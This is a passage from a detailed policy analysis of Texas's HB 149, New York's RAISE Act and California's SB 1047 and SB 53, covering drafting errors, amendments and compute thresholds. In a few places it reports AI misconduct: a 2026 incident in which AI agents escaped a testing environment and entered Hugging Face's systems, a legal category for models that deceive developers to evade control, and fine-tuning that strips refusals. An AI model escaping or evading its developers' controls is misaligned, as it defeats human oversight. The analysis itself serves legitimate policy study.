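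Capriglione introduced other errors when he revised the draft. The draft had covered every Texas resident. HB 1709 covered decisions about a "consumer's" employment, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context, which might well exclude a job applicant. The draft had also set a daily fine for companies that carried on "without complying with" the law, whereas HB 1709 fined a company that had broken the law and "continues to operate with the provisions of this chapter", wording that would penalize the company for complying.

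Two errors were more technical. The draft defined an AI system as one that learns from how its own past actions affect its environment. A robot might do this, but a credit model trained once on old loans doesn't, so the draft arguably missed many of the systems it was meant to cover. HB 1709 corrected this with a definition based on machine learning, but it kept the second error, a ban on any system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual images, which would include almost any general image generator. HB 149 bans only systems whose maker has the "sole intent" of producing such images. This overcorrects, because a company could avoid the ban by giving its product one other purpose.

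HB 149 was even more poorly drafted when Capriglione filed it. The Texas Legislature's copy of the March text defines "personal data" twice in identical words and fines companies for failing to cure violations that are "uncurable". One sentence about the AI council ends at a comma. Cutting the bill had also broadened one right. HB 1709 would have let people appeal consequential decisions by high-risk systems, but HB 149 dropped those terms and would have let them appeal any AI decision that harmed their "welfare".

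The House committee replaced the whole text on 2 April and approved the new version 13 to 0 (Texas House, 2025). The enacted law contains none of these mistakes and drops the right of appeal.

The Senate also made a useful technical fix. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), dated 20 May, describes a ban on intentionally developing a system "capable of" sexual conversation while posing as a child. Most general chatbots could be made to do this. In the version the Senate passed three days later, the ban covered only a system that "engages in" such conversations.

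### What is still unclear

Several passages in Texas's enacted law are questionably drafted, though no sponsor, committee or court is known to have identified a drafting error in it. The Senate Research Center's analysis summarises the bill section by section without criticism.

The most serious drafting problem is in the defence for companies that discover their own violations. As filed, HB 149 protected a company that "discovers and cures" a violation. The final law protects a defendant that "discovers" one through testing or feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, and it no longer mentions curing. Read literally, the law would let a company find a violation, leave it uncorrected and escape liability. A warning letter from the attorney general might also count as feedback.

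Legislators may have wanted to reward companies for testing. But TCJL, which welcomed the House committee's changes, described them as protecting defendants "operating in good faith", and a company that ignores a known violation is not acting in good faith. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, because the literal one would make the fines almost useless.

Another problem is that the law uses two terms for government bodies. Its bans on social scoring and biometric identification apply to a "governmental entity", which it defines to exclude public universities and hospital districts. But its duty to disclose chatbots falls on a "governmental agency", which it does not define, so a state university cannot be sure whether it must label its admissions chatbot. The mismatch seems to date from the bill's last days in the Senate, because the Senate Research Center does not list "governmental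 entity" among the committee version's definitions.

The disclosure section also requires health-care providers who use AI in treatment to give patients "the disclosure under Subsection (b)." Subsection (b) covers government chatbots and requires a notice that the person is interacting with an AI system. A private doctor who uses software to read an X-ray could reasonably wonder whether the rule applies to her, and what to say if it does, since her patient never interacts with the software.

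The law has other, less serious faults. It presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", wording left over from HB 1709, but the chapter no longer requires reasonable care. It also sets much higher fines for "uncurable" violations without defining them, so courts will have to decide which violations qualify.

### Passage and the first year

The House passed the bill almost unanimously in April 2025, and the Senate passed an amended version 31 to 0 on 23 May. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 May by 121 to 17, according to the certificate on the final text. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

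The attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to put up the complaint website. The final text excuses state agencies from any duty to act that the legislature has not specifically funded. Texas had no regular session in 2026 in which to amend the law, and no enforcement action under it is publicly known.

### Better drafted, or just shorter?

HB 149 is better written than HB 1709 where the two cover the same subject. HB 1709 would have banned anyone from classifying people by personal characteristics to produce a "social score or similar categorical estimation", which might have outlawed ordinary credit scores. HB 149 applies the ban only to government, and only where the score could lead to unfair treatment or infringe someone's rights. Much of the improvement came from the House committee.

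Texas stopped regulating high-risk systems and accidental discrimination, rather than defining the first more clearly or writing a fairer test for the second. Capriglione could have corrected HB 1709's known errors in a page or two, with changes such as restoring the draft's definition of "consumer" and repairing the sentence about daily fines. The cost of the duties and the hostility of industry explain the retreat better than those errors do. The shorter law requires much less of companies, but it has a drafting error too, because the words "and cures" were dropped from a sentence that had worked when he filed it.

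## Why did New York rewrite the RAISE Act after passing it?

New York cut down the RAISE Act after passing it, whereas Capriglione cut down his Texas bill before either chamber had voted on it. The Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June 2025, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, and the Assembly passed it the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul then insisted on a different text. The resulting law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the bill's name and subject but very little of its wording.

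### Three versions in three months

The first version, from March 2025, already required safety plans and 72-hour incident reports and banned the deployment of dangerous models. It also required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers.

The bill avoided two of SB 1047's mistakes, perhaps because Bores had trained in computer science. A company had to write a safety plan before training its first very large model, but the text published by the New York State Senate excused it from describing its tests at that stage. The definition of "deploy" also left out evaluation, so a developer could test a model without first having to show it was safe.

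Bores and Gounardes amended the bill on 3 June and 9 June. New York has no committee analyses like California's to explain such changes, and it is mostly unclear who asked for them.

The 3 June version, also published by the New York State Senate, changed the maximum fine for a first violation from 5% of what a company had spent on computing for its frontier models to $10 million. For later violations, it changed the maximum from 15% of that spending to $30 million. The maximums stayed the same for a company that had spent $200 million but fell by nine tenths for one that had spent $2 billion. The change also removed a flaw in the earlier version, which applied the percentages to the spending that the company itself had reported. If a company never filed a report, a court would have had no figure from which to calculate the fine.

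The sponsors also replaced an undefined term in the testing requirement that day. The March text required developers to check whether someone could misuse a model in a way that would "produce critical risk". The sponsors changed this to "increase the risk of critical harm", using a term the bill defined.

The 9 June version cut the most from the bill, dropping the audits, the whistleblower protections for employees and the duty to write a safety plan before training. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributes the removal of the audits to concerns about their cost and effectiveness. It also cites Bores's view that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the whistleblower section. If he was right, the bill lost little by dropping that section, though it had also protected unpaid advisers. The audits were a bigger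 loss. The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended outside audits in its final report, which came out within days of the vote in New York.

The sponsors also made it harder to blame a developer for what other people did with its model. Previously, the developer's activities only had to make the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Now they had to be a substantial factor in the harm, which also had to be foreseeable and preventable. Another change made the requirements stricter by adding catastrophes to the definition of a "safety incident". The earlier definition listed only warning signs, such as the theft of a model, so a company might not have had to report a catastrophe that came without any of them.

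The last-minute editing left two drafting errors in the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The clause on who may read a company's full safety plan names the attorney general twice, once with "and" and once with "or", so a developer could not tell whether it had to open the plan to two offices or one. Another clause was meant to preserve a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. It begins "Nothing in this subdivision", but the subdivision contains only that clause, so read literally it has no effect. The 2026 text changes "subdivision" to "article", which is good evidence that the original was a mistake.

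### Six months of bargaining

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Hochul in June to veto the bill. It called the goal "laudable" but objected to how the legislature had constructed the bill, the Kiowa County Press reported. In *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the free-market Reason Foundation criticized the authority the bill gave to state agencies, particularly the attorney general.

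On 12 December a group of parents also wrote to Hochul, asking her to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Their letter, *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (Tech Oversight Project, 2025), accused some of the largest AI companies of "an aggressive lobbying campaign". The RAISE Act would have done little about the harms these parents described, because it covered only disasters on a much larger scale.

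New York's procedure favoured the governor, Kathy Hochul. By custom, the legislature does not send her a bill until she asks for it, and she did not receive the RAISE Act until 9 December. If the talks had failed, she could have vetoed it, and the sponsors would have had to start again. To get her signature, the sponsors had to promise to amend the law afterwards. No rule obliges the legislature to keep such a promise, though MultiState notes that no legislature has broken one. Hochul has used these agreements more than any of her predecessors, on about one in seven of the bills she receives.

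Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with the exact wording of California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stricter provisions back in. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that she proposed her cuts after lobbying by the technology industry.

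Lobbying probably mattered, but copying California also made compliance cheaper for companies that sell the same model in both states, since they could follow one set of rules instead of two. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed the deal for this reason. States also had a new motive to act together, because President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding their AI laws a week before Hochul signed the bill (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

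### Did the bill lack "adequate specificity"?

Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum. She wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her as calling the agreed changes "certain clarifications".

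Much of the June text was very specific. It set the computing and spending thresholds that brought a model under the law, the number of victims that made a harm "critical", and the size of the fines. It listed the three things an incident report had to contain. Companies had to keep their test records for as long as they deployed a model and five years afterwards.

The most important duties were vaguer. Developers had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and could not deploy a model if the risk of critical harm was "unreasonable". If a developer's tests suggested that its model raised a novice's chance of making a working nerve agent from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, the developer could not have worked out from the text whether that was unreasonable. Courts settle similar questions in negligence cases, usually after an accident, but the developer would have had to decide before release.

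The bill also left unclear what a company had to do about models it had already released. Its duties, including writing a safety plan, applied "before deploying" a model, which was impossible for a model already deployed. "Deploy" could be read to include continuing to offer a model, but the text did not settle the point.

So Hochul's complaint had some basis. The bill had required each safety plan to be detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company was following it, but the sponsors dropped that requirement on 9 June, three days before the vote. Restoring it would have answered part of her complaint.

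It was also unclear whether SB 53 would fix the vagueness. A critic quoted in the Kiowa County Press had called that bill "untethered to measurable standards" and its reporting duties "vague".

### What changed

The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals and replaces the whole June text. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the safety plans, the reports that developers publish with each model, and the definition of catastrophic risk all match California's. The opening list of AI's benefits includes "wildfire forecasting and prevention", which seems a more typical concern for California than for New York. The heavier duties now fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, instead of those that had spent $100 million on computing.

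| | Text passed in June 2025 | Final text | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | "Reasonable" protections against critical harm | Must cover ten listed subjects, and the company must follow it | Clarification |
| State's access to the plan | Attorney general can read it almost in full | No express right to read what the company has redacted | Weakening |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Weakening |
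| Size of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Some of each |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Critical harm, or events that show an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have already hurt someone | Weakening |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate rule | Report within 24 hours | Addition |
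| Use inside the company | Counts as deployment, so the ban applies | Summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months | Weakening, with a new duty |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakening |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney general can seek one | No such provision | Weakening |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Addition |

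Hochul's word "clarifications" best fits the changes to the safety plans. The June text left each company to decide what its plan should discuss, apart from testing and cybersecurity. The final text lists subjects such as outside assessment, responding to incidents and the risks of using a model internally. But it lets each company set its own thresholds for a dangerous capability, and the company must follow its own plan. A cautious company can therefore break the law by missing a target it set for itself, while a careless company that set no such target would not break the law by doing the same thing. The June text would have applied the same ban to both.

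The legislature changed policy when it removed the ban. If the wording was too vague, legislators could have kept the ban and defined "unreasonable", or protected developers who passed certain tests.

The final text broadened the definition of harm in some ways and narrowed it in others. It covers a model that helps a terrorist kill 60 people with a nerve agent, which the June text would not have. It also adds a new danger, a model that evades the control of its developer or user. But the damage must now come from a single incident. If a model acting on its own committed 30 separate frauds that cost $50 million each, the June text would have covered the $1.5 billion total, while the final text may not. The final text also excludes a fall in a company's share price from the damage.

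The rewrite kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Gounardes's office contrasted with California's 15 days in a New York State Senate press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. But the deadline now applies to far fewer events. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the June text would have given the company 72 hours to report the theft, provided the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text, the company has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, which is too late for the report to serve as an early warning.

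A July 2026 incident shows how the two versions differ. A swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Neither version was in force at the time. The June text covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this showed an increased risk, so the escape would probably have qualified. The final text covers an escape without injuries only if the model used deception to get around its developer's controls and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer could dispute both conditions.

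The legislators' main gain is the new office. Large frontier developers must register with it every two years and pay for its work. It will publish a yearly report from 2028, and it can require companies to disclose more than the statute does. That power makes the Reason Foundation's objection stronger than it was in June, when the bill gave no agency the power to write rules. The office can also share safety reports with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a platform that financial regulators already use. This is one advantage of putting AI safety in a department that supervises banks.

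### Errors in the new text

Joining California's provisions to New York's additions produced several mismatches, the most important of which affects the confidentiality of risk summaries. Section 1422 requires large frontier developers to send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and these are evidently meant to be confidential. But the clause that exempts the summaries from the state's public records law refers to summaries under section 1421, which is about documents that companies publish. Read literally, the clause doesn't cover the section 1422 summaries, although a separate clause does exempt any that the office forwards to another agency. A judge would probably apply the exemption as intended, and a company could also try to claim that a summary contains trade secrets.

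The registration section, which New York added, has more slips. It requires a company to register if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state, but the fine for not registering covers only companies that do so "in part". On a literal reading, a company that did all this work in New York would escape the fine. The sentence on the fine also refers to a "large frontier model", although the law defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A passage on shareholders mentions "such owner" three times without introducing an owner. The drafters may have borrowed the wording from another statute, and "such owner" is still in the code on the New York State Senate's website.

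The penalties may also have a gap. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. The legislature may have wanted to spare smaller companies.

### When does the law take effect?

The June text, which Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027, but she did not sign it until 27 March. The June text, including its ban on dangerous models and its $30 million fines, was therefore technically in force for eight days, though nobody is known to have tried to enforce it.

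The amendment's starting date is also confusing, because the new provisions take effect on the same date as the 2025 act, which had arguably taken effect already. The state treats the date as 1 January 2027, and a court would almost certainly agree.

Between December and March, lawyers had to choose whether to explain the signed act or the pending amendment to their clients. The signed act required compliance by 19 March 2026, while the amendment would have allowed nine months longer. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* distinguished the "Signed Act" from the "Amended Act". Other summaries were less careful. One on JD Supra described incident reports to the attorney general, as in the June text. Another, in the National Law Review, said it would cover the final version but listed employee protections that the sponsors had deleted before the bill passed.

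### The sponsors try again

Both sponsors publicly praised the result. In the governor's press release, reposted as *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*, Gounardes called it an "enormous win" for safety and Bores called it "a major victory". They had kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a regulator. City & State called the law "watered down" in a headline, and Berman and Oberfield wrote that the negotiations had considerably reduced the bill's reach. The comparison above supports the critics on the release ban, the incident reports and the fines.

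Gounardes soon tried to restore some of the lost provisions. In May 2026 he introduced a Senate bill to have outsiders verify that developers comply with the law. In October he and Assembly Member Jordan Wright proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0". According to StateScoop, it would require state-licensed examiners to assess companies' safety practices and would let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. It would also let the state limit the computing power that developers use, which no version of the original bill did. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the proposal, argued that regulators need independent experts who can question a company's claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". A new legislature begins in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

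Meanwhile, the state is preparing to enforce the current law. Hochul announced in early 2026 that a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) would oversee the state's AI laws, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect: Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

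DIGIT opened registration on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large frontier developers have until 1 January to sign up. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules by late November, though it could use them to settle some open points, such as how to divide its costs among the companies that must pay them.

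## Where did the compute thresholds come from, and do they catch the right models?

New York's final law covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as do California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. The number comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report models above that threshold to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Wiener had already put the number into SB 1047, and the RAISE Act's sponsors used it two months after the order was revoked.

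Biden's order also had a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. None of the state bills included it.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations was a guess about where danger might begin. No model trained with that much computing was known to exist, so nobody could have tested whether such models were dangerous. In June 2024, eight months after the order, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any existing model. The European Union had chosen a lower threshold, 10^25. State legislators spent the next two years adding other criteria to the American one.

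| Text | Models covered | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order, October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations | None |
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Over 10^26, or similar performance | None |
| SB 1047, June 2024 onwards | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Over 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Developer has spent over $100 million in total, and over $5 million on one model |
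| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Same, but a distilled model must cost over $5 million | Developer has spent over $100 million in total |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Over 10^26 | None |
| SB 53, as enacted | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |

### From "similar performance" to $100 million

In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with that much compute on benchmarks commonly used to test AI ability.

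According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the stray words "in 2024", which Wiener agreed to remove, were in the first paragraph of this definition. If they applied to the 10^26 test, they might have limited it to models trained that year, and a company could have avoided it by waiting until January to train its model.

As Mowshowitz describes the version of SB 1047 that stood until June, its performance test compared a new model with what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a test tied to 2024 would have covered models trained with less and less of it. If better methods halved the operations needed each year, by 2027 the test would have covered a model trained with about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

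Wiener dropped the performance test two weeks after the Senate passed the bill, in the version dated 5 June in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). From then on, the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. The dollar threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026.

Wiener's change affected which models the bill would cover as well as how it was worded. Mowshowitz called it "The Big Flip" because a bill that would have grown stricter over time would now grow weaker, and he blamed industry lobbying. The new test had one clear advantage, since a company can estimate the cost of a training run before it starts but can only guess at the benchmark scores.

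### The price of a chip-hour

At first, the cost test seemed to add little to the compute threshold. Akin's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), written the day after the bill appeared, put the cost of 10^26 operations at over $100 million. By July, Foley & Lardner considered the compute and cost thresholds about equal.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what a well-run training job could get from a leading chip in 2024. The sum is then:

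- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of one chip's work
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours

The bill covers the model at $2 an hour, when training costs $139 million, but not below $1.44 an hour, when the cost falls under $100 million. If prices fall that far, two companies could train identical models a year apart, and only the first would have to write a safety plan.

The bill also referred to the average price of "cloud compute" without specifying which chips to price, and chips differ a good deal in how much computation they provide per dollar. Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on A100s, an older chip. A company that trained a model just above 10^26 operations could have used either figure, though one is below the bill's $100 million threshold and the other is above it.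 The bill left the assessment to the developer, as long as it was reasonable.

This ambiguity mattered only near the threshold. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a model trained with 10^27 operations costs about $1.4 billion, and the price would have to fall to 14 cents an hour before the bill stopped covering it. Mowshowitz expected the biggest models to stay far above the threshold. But as computing got cheaper, the bill would gradually have stopped covering models just above 10^26 operations, whether or not they were safe.

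### How much fine-tuning makes a new model?

SB 1047 needed a second threshold for companies that fine-tune someone else's model, and Wiener changed it twice in one summer. The June 5 text treated a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the operations in the original training. A fine-tuner could apply this rule only if it knew the original total, so the original developer had to supply enough information to calculate it.

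Two weeks later, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. This made little difference for a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, because 25% of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the limit fell by almost nine tenths, from 25% of the original training compute to 3%. Sharp and Tosney, the committee's analysts, described the new limit as nearly a third of the original training, which is right only for a model at the 10^26 threshold.

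The August amendments added a second condition, that the fine-tuning must cost at least $10 million. At $2 a chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the condition exempted nobody at first. It would have protected developers later, because a state agency could have lowered the limit on operations from 2027 but, as Calvin points out, no agency could have changed the $10 million. At the same rental price, $10 million buys 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so setting the limit below that would have had no practical effect.

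Calvin also describes a fix for people who download open models. They often cannot tell how much fine-tuning a model had before its release, so the August text counted only the fine-tuning they did themselves.

Sharp and Tosney doubted that any limit this high made sense, because about 100 examples can begin to change a model's behaviour. That is one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. If training GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations, in line with the staff's estimate for the leading models of the time, the same fraction of its compute is 1.5 × 10^17 operations. One chip at the speed assumed above would perform them in under seven minutes. The legal limit was about 200 million times that number of operations.

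This proves that a customer can change a model's behaviour very cheaply, but not that a customer can make a safe model dangerous at that price. A hundred examples may teach a model to answer in the style of a law firm, but probably not to design a virus if it never learned the biology. They might stop it refusing dangerous requests, but then the dangerous knowledge would have come from the original training, which is a reason to keep the original developer responsible. The comparison shows that the threshold misses some important changes, but not where a better one would be. Sharp and Tosney recognised this, and hoped that later evidence would show how much fine-tuning it takes to make a safe model unsafe.

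### New York's spending and distillation tests

Bores tried to address a gap that SB 1047 had left on distillation. In New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced in March 2025, any model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model, however little it cost. A large developer that spent $50,000 on a small distilled model would have had to treat it like its flagship model. The sponsors added the $5 million minimum for distilled models before the bill passed in June.

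Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) misreads the bill when it calls this clause a "trap" for startups. The New York State Senate's June text required safety plans only from a "large developer", which must have spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The law firm imagines a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety plans for disasters with 100 victims, but that company could not have spent enough to be covered.

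The distillation clause was too narrow because it covered only companies that were already large, or that had spent over $100 million on distilled models alone. A startup could distil a frontier model for $6 million and have no duties, even if the result was nearly as capable as the original.

The wording had other gaps. A distilled model was covered only if the model it was distilled from exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, so a model distilled from another distilled model arguably escaped. The definition also mentioned only "supervised learning", in which a model learns from examples of good answers. A company could have argued that the definition did not cover reinforcement learning, in which the larger model only grades the smaller one's attempts.

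The June text also based cost on only the computing in a model's "final training run", while the March text had included all the computing used in training. The aim may have been to leave out failed experiments. But companies often train a model in stages, and it isn't clear whether the final run means all the stages that produced the finished model or only the last one. If the first stage cost $90 million and a later round of reinforcement learning cost $40 million, the model's cost could be $130 million, which is above the threshold, or $40 million, which is below it.

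No sponsor or court has confirmed any of these as drafting errors. The 2026 amendment removed all the spending and distillation tests.

### Is size a good measure of danger?

In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047's focus on size would miss small but dangerous models, giving the public "a false sense of security", and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

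A later analysis by California committee staff contains a good example of his first complaint. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for a hearing that July, lists this among the "risks of frontier models". But SB 53 would not have covered the system, which was small and specialised and took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

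The second complaint is weaker. One company could use a general chatbot to write emails while someone else asks the same model about nerve agents, and the developer doesn't know in advance who will ask for what. Newsom's alternative, regulating risky uses, works better for a hiring tool than for a model with millions of possible uses.

Distillation, cheaper training and the growing use of computing after training all make size a worse guide to ability. A company can have a model write 100 solutions to a problem and pick the best one, or let it reason for an hour before answering. Either can improve the results without adding to the training total. Both current laws do count reinforcement learning done after the main training run. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the 10^26 threshold counts later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the initial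 training, so a company can no longer stay under it by splitting its training into stages.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the number of models the threshold covers is uncertain. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an undated article with a chart that runs to 2025, counted only three, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since, as companies have trained larger models. The article also describes a power for California's attorney general that legislators removed from SB 53 before it passed, so it may be unreliable on other details.

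### The case for a first filter

Newsom's expert group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, judged compute an imperfect measure but possibly the best cost-based one. They concluded that thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter" to find developers who deserve a closer look.

A filter can misjudge how dangerous some models are, as long as it is easy to apply, hard to dispute, and unlikely to miss the most dangerous ones. Training compute meets the first two requirements well. A company can estimate it in advance, and a regulator can check the total against the company's chips and electricity use more easily than it can check a claim about how capable a model is.

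The group's advice implies a second stage, in which someone examines the models the filter picks out. The European Union's AI Act has something like this. It starts from 10^25 operations, but regulators can also consider a model's benchmark scores, the size of its training data, or whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can warn them about a dangerous model below every threshold.

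SB 53 has no second stage of that kind, but its duties are much lighter than SB 1047's. If a harmless model exceeds 10^26 operations, its developer has to publish some documents. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to hire an auditor and risk a lawsuit. A rough threshold therefore does less damage under SB 53, which may be why Newsom signed the bill in September 2025 with the same threshold he had criticised a year earlier.

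The staff who explained the threshold to legislators sometimes got the unit wrong. The July analysis describes SB 53 as applying to developers with access to 10^26 operations "per second", but the bill counts the total operations in a whole training run. At the speed assumed above, a company would need 250 billion chips to perform 10^26 operations every second. A legislator who relied on the analysis would not have known how large a covered model was.

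### Why $500 million in revenue?

Some people would rather regulate companies than models. Many of the dangers depend on how a company behaves, including how well it guards its weights, what it does with unreleased models, and how it responds when something goes wrong. A threshold applied to each model separately would not cover a company that trained ten powerful models just below 10^26 operations. A test based on the company also doesn't weaken as chips get cheaper.

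SB 53 eventually combined the two approaches. Wiener's text of early July 2025 covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with no cost test. The privacy committee then added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid burdening startups. Its staff took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. Anthropic's own revenue was well above $100 million, so its proposal would exempt smaller rivals but not Anthropic itself.

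In September, legislators raised the figure to $500 million. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't identify who asked for it. The main trade groups evidently wanted something else. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model.

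Newsom's experts supported them. The July analysis had justified the revenue test by quoting the experts' doubts about relying on compute alone. But the same experts had warned against tests based on a company's general size, which "may inadvertently ignore key players" and could bring in large firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem because a company must also have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but its revenue test can still miss key players with lower revenue.

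DeepSeek is a poor example, though. The company says its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. At the speed assumed above, that is about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. SB 53 would have missed the model with or without the revenue test, so the case counts against the compute threshold, which the trade groups did not challenge.

They also exaggerated when they wrote that the bill applied only to companies with $500 million in revenue. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that smaller frontier developers must still publish basic transparency reports and respect the whistleblower protections. Smaller developers must also report serious incidents, but they do not have to publish a safety framework or summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

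New York adopted the $500 million test because Governor Hochul wanted the state's law to match California's. The National Law Review quotes the aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Three imaginary developers show how much the choice of test matters:

| Developer | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $417 million | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties only |
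| A software company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $83 million, at $1 a chip-hour | Not covered | Not covered | Fully covered |
| A startup with $20 million in revenue distils a frontier model for $6 million | Not covered | No duties | Not covered |

The laboratory in the first row is the most worrying omission, because it has the largest model of the three and more than enough money to write a safety plan. If the aim is to spare companies that cannot afford to comply, a test of spending or capital would do that better than a test of sales.

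The revenue test also responds late to growth, because both laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales jumped from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until 2028. But the laws count affiliates' revenue along with the developer's, so a rich parent company cannot avoid those duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no customers.

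These are policy choices, since the legislature meant to spare companies with low revenue and the wording does so. The revenue test is also better drafted than SB 1047's cost test, because a company can find its revenue in its accounts and nobody has to decide which chips to price.

### Who can change the number?

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, and the bills differ in who may correct it.

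| Text | Who can change the threshold | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | A state agency, every year from 2027 | Could not change the $100 million or $10 million tests |
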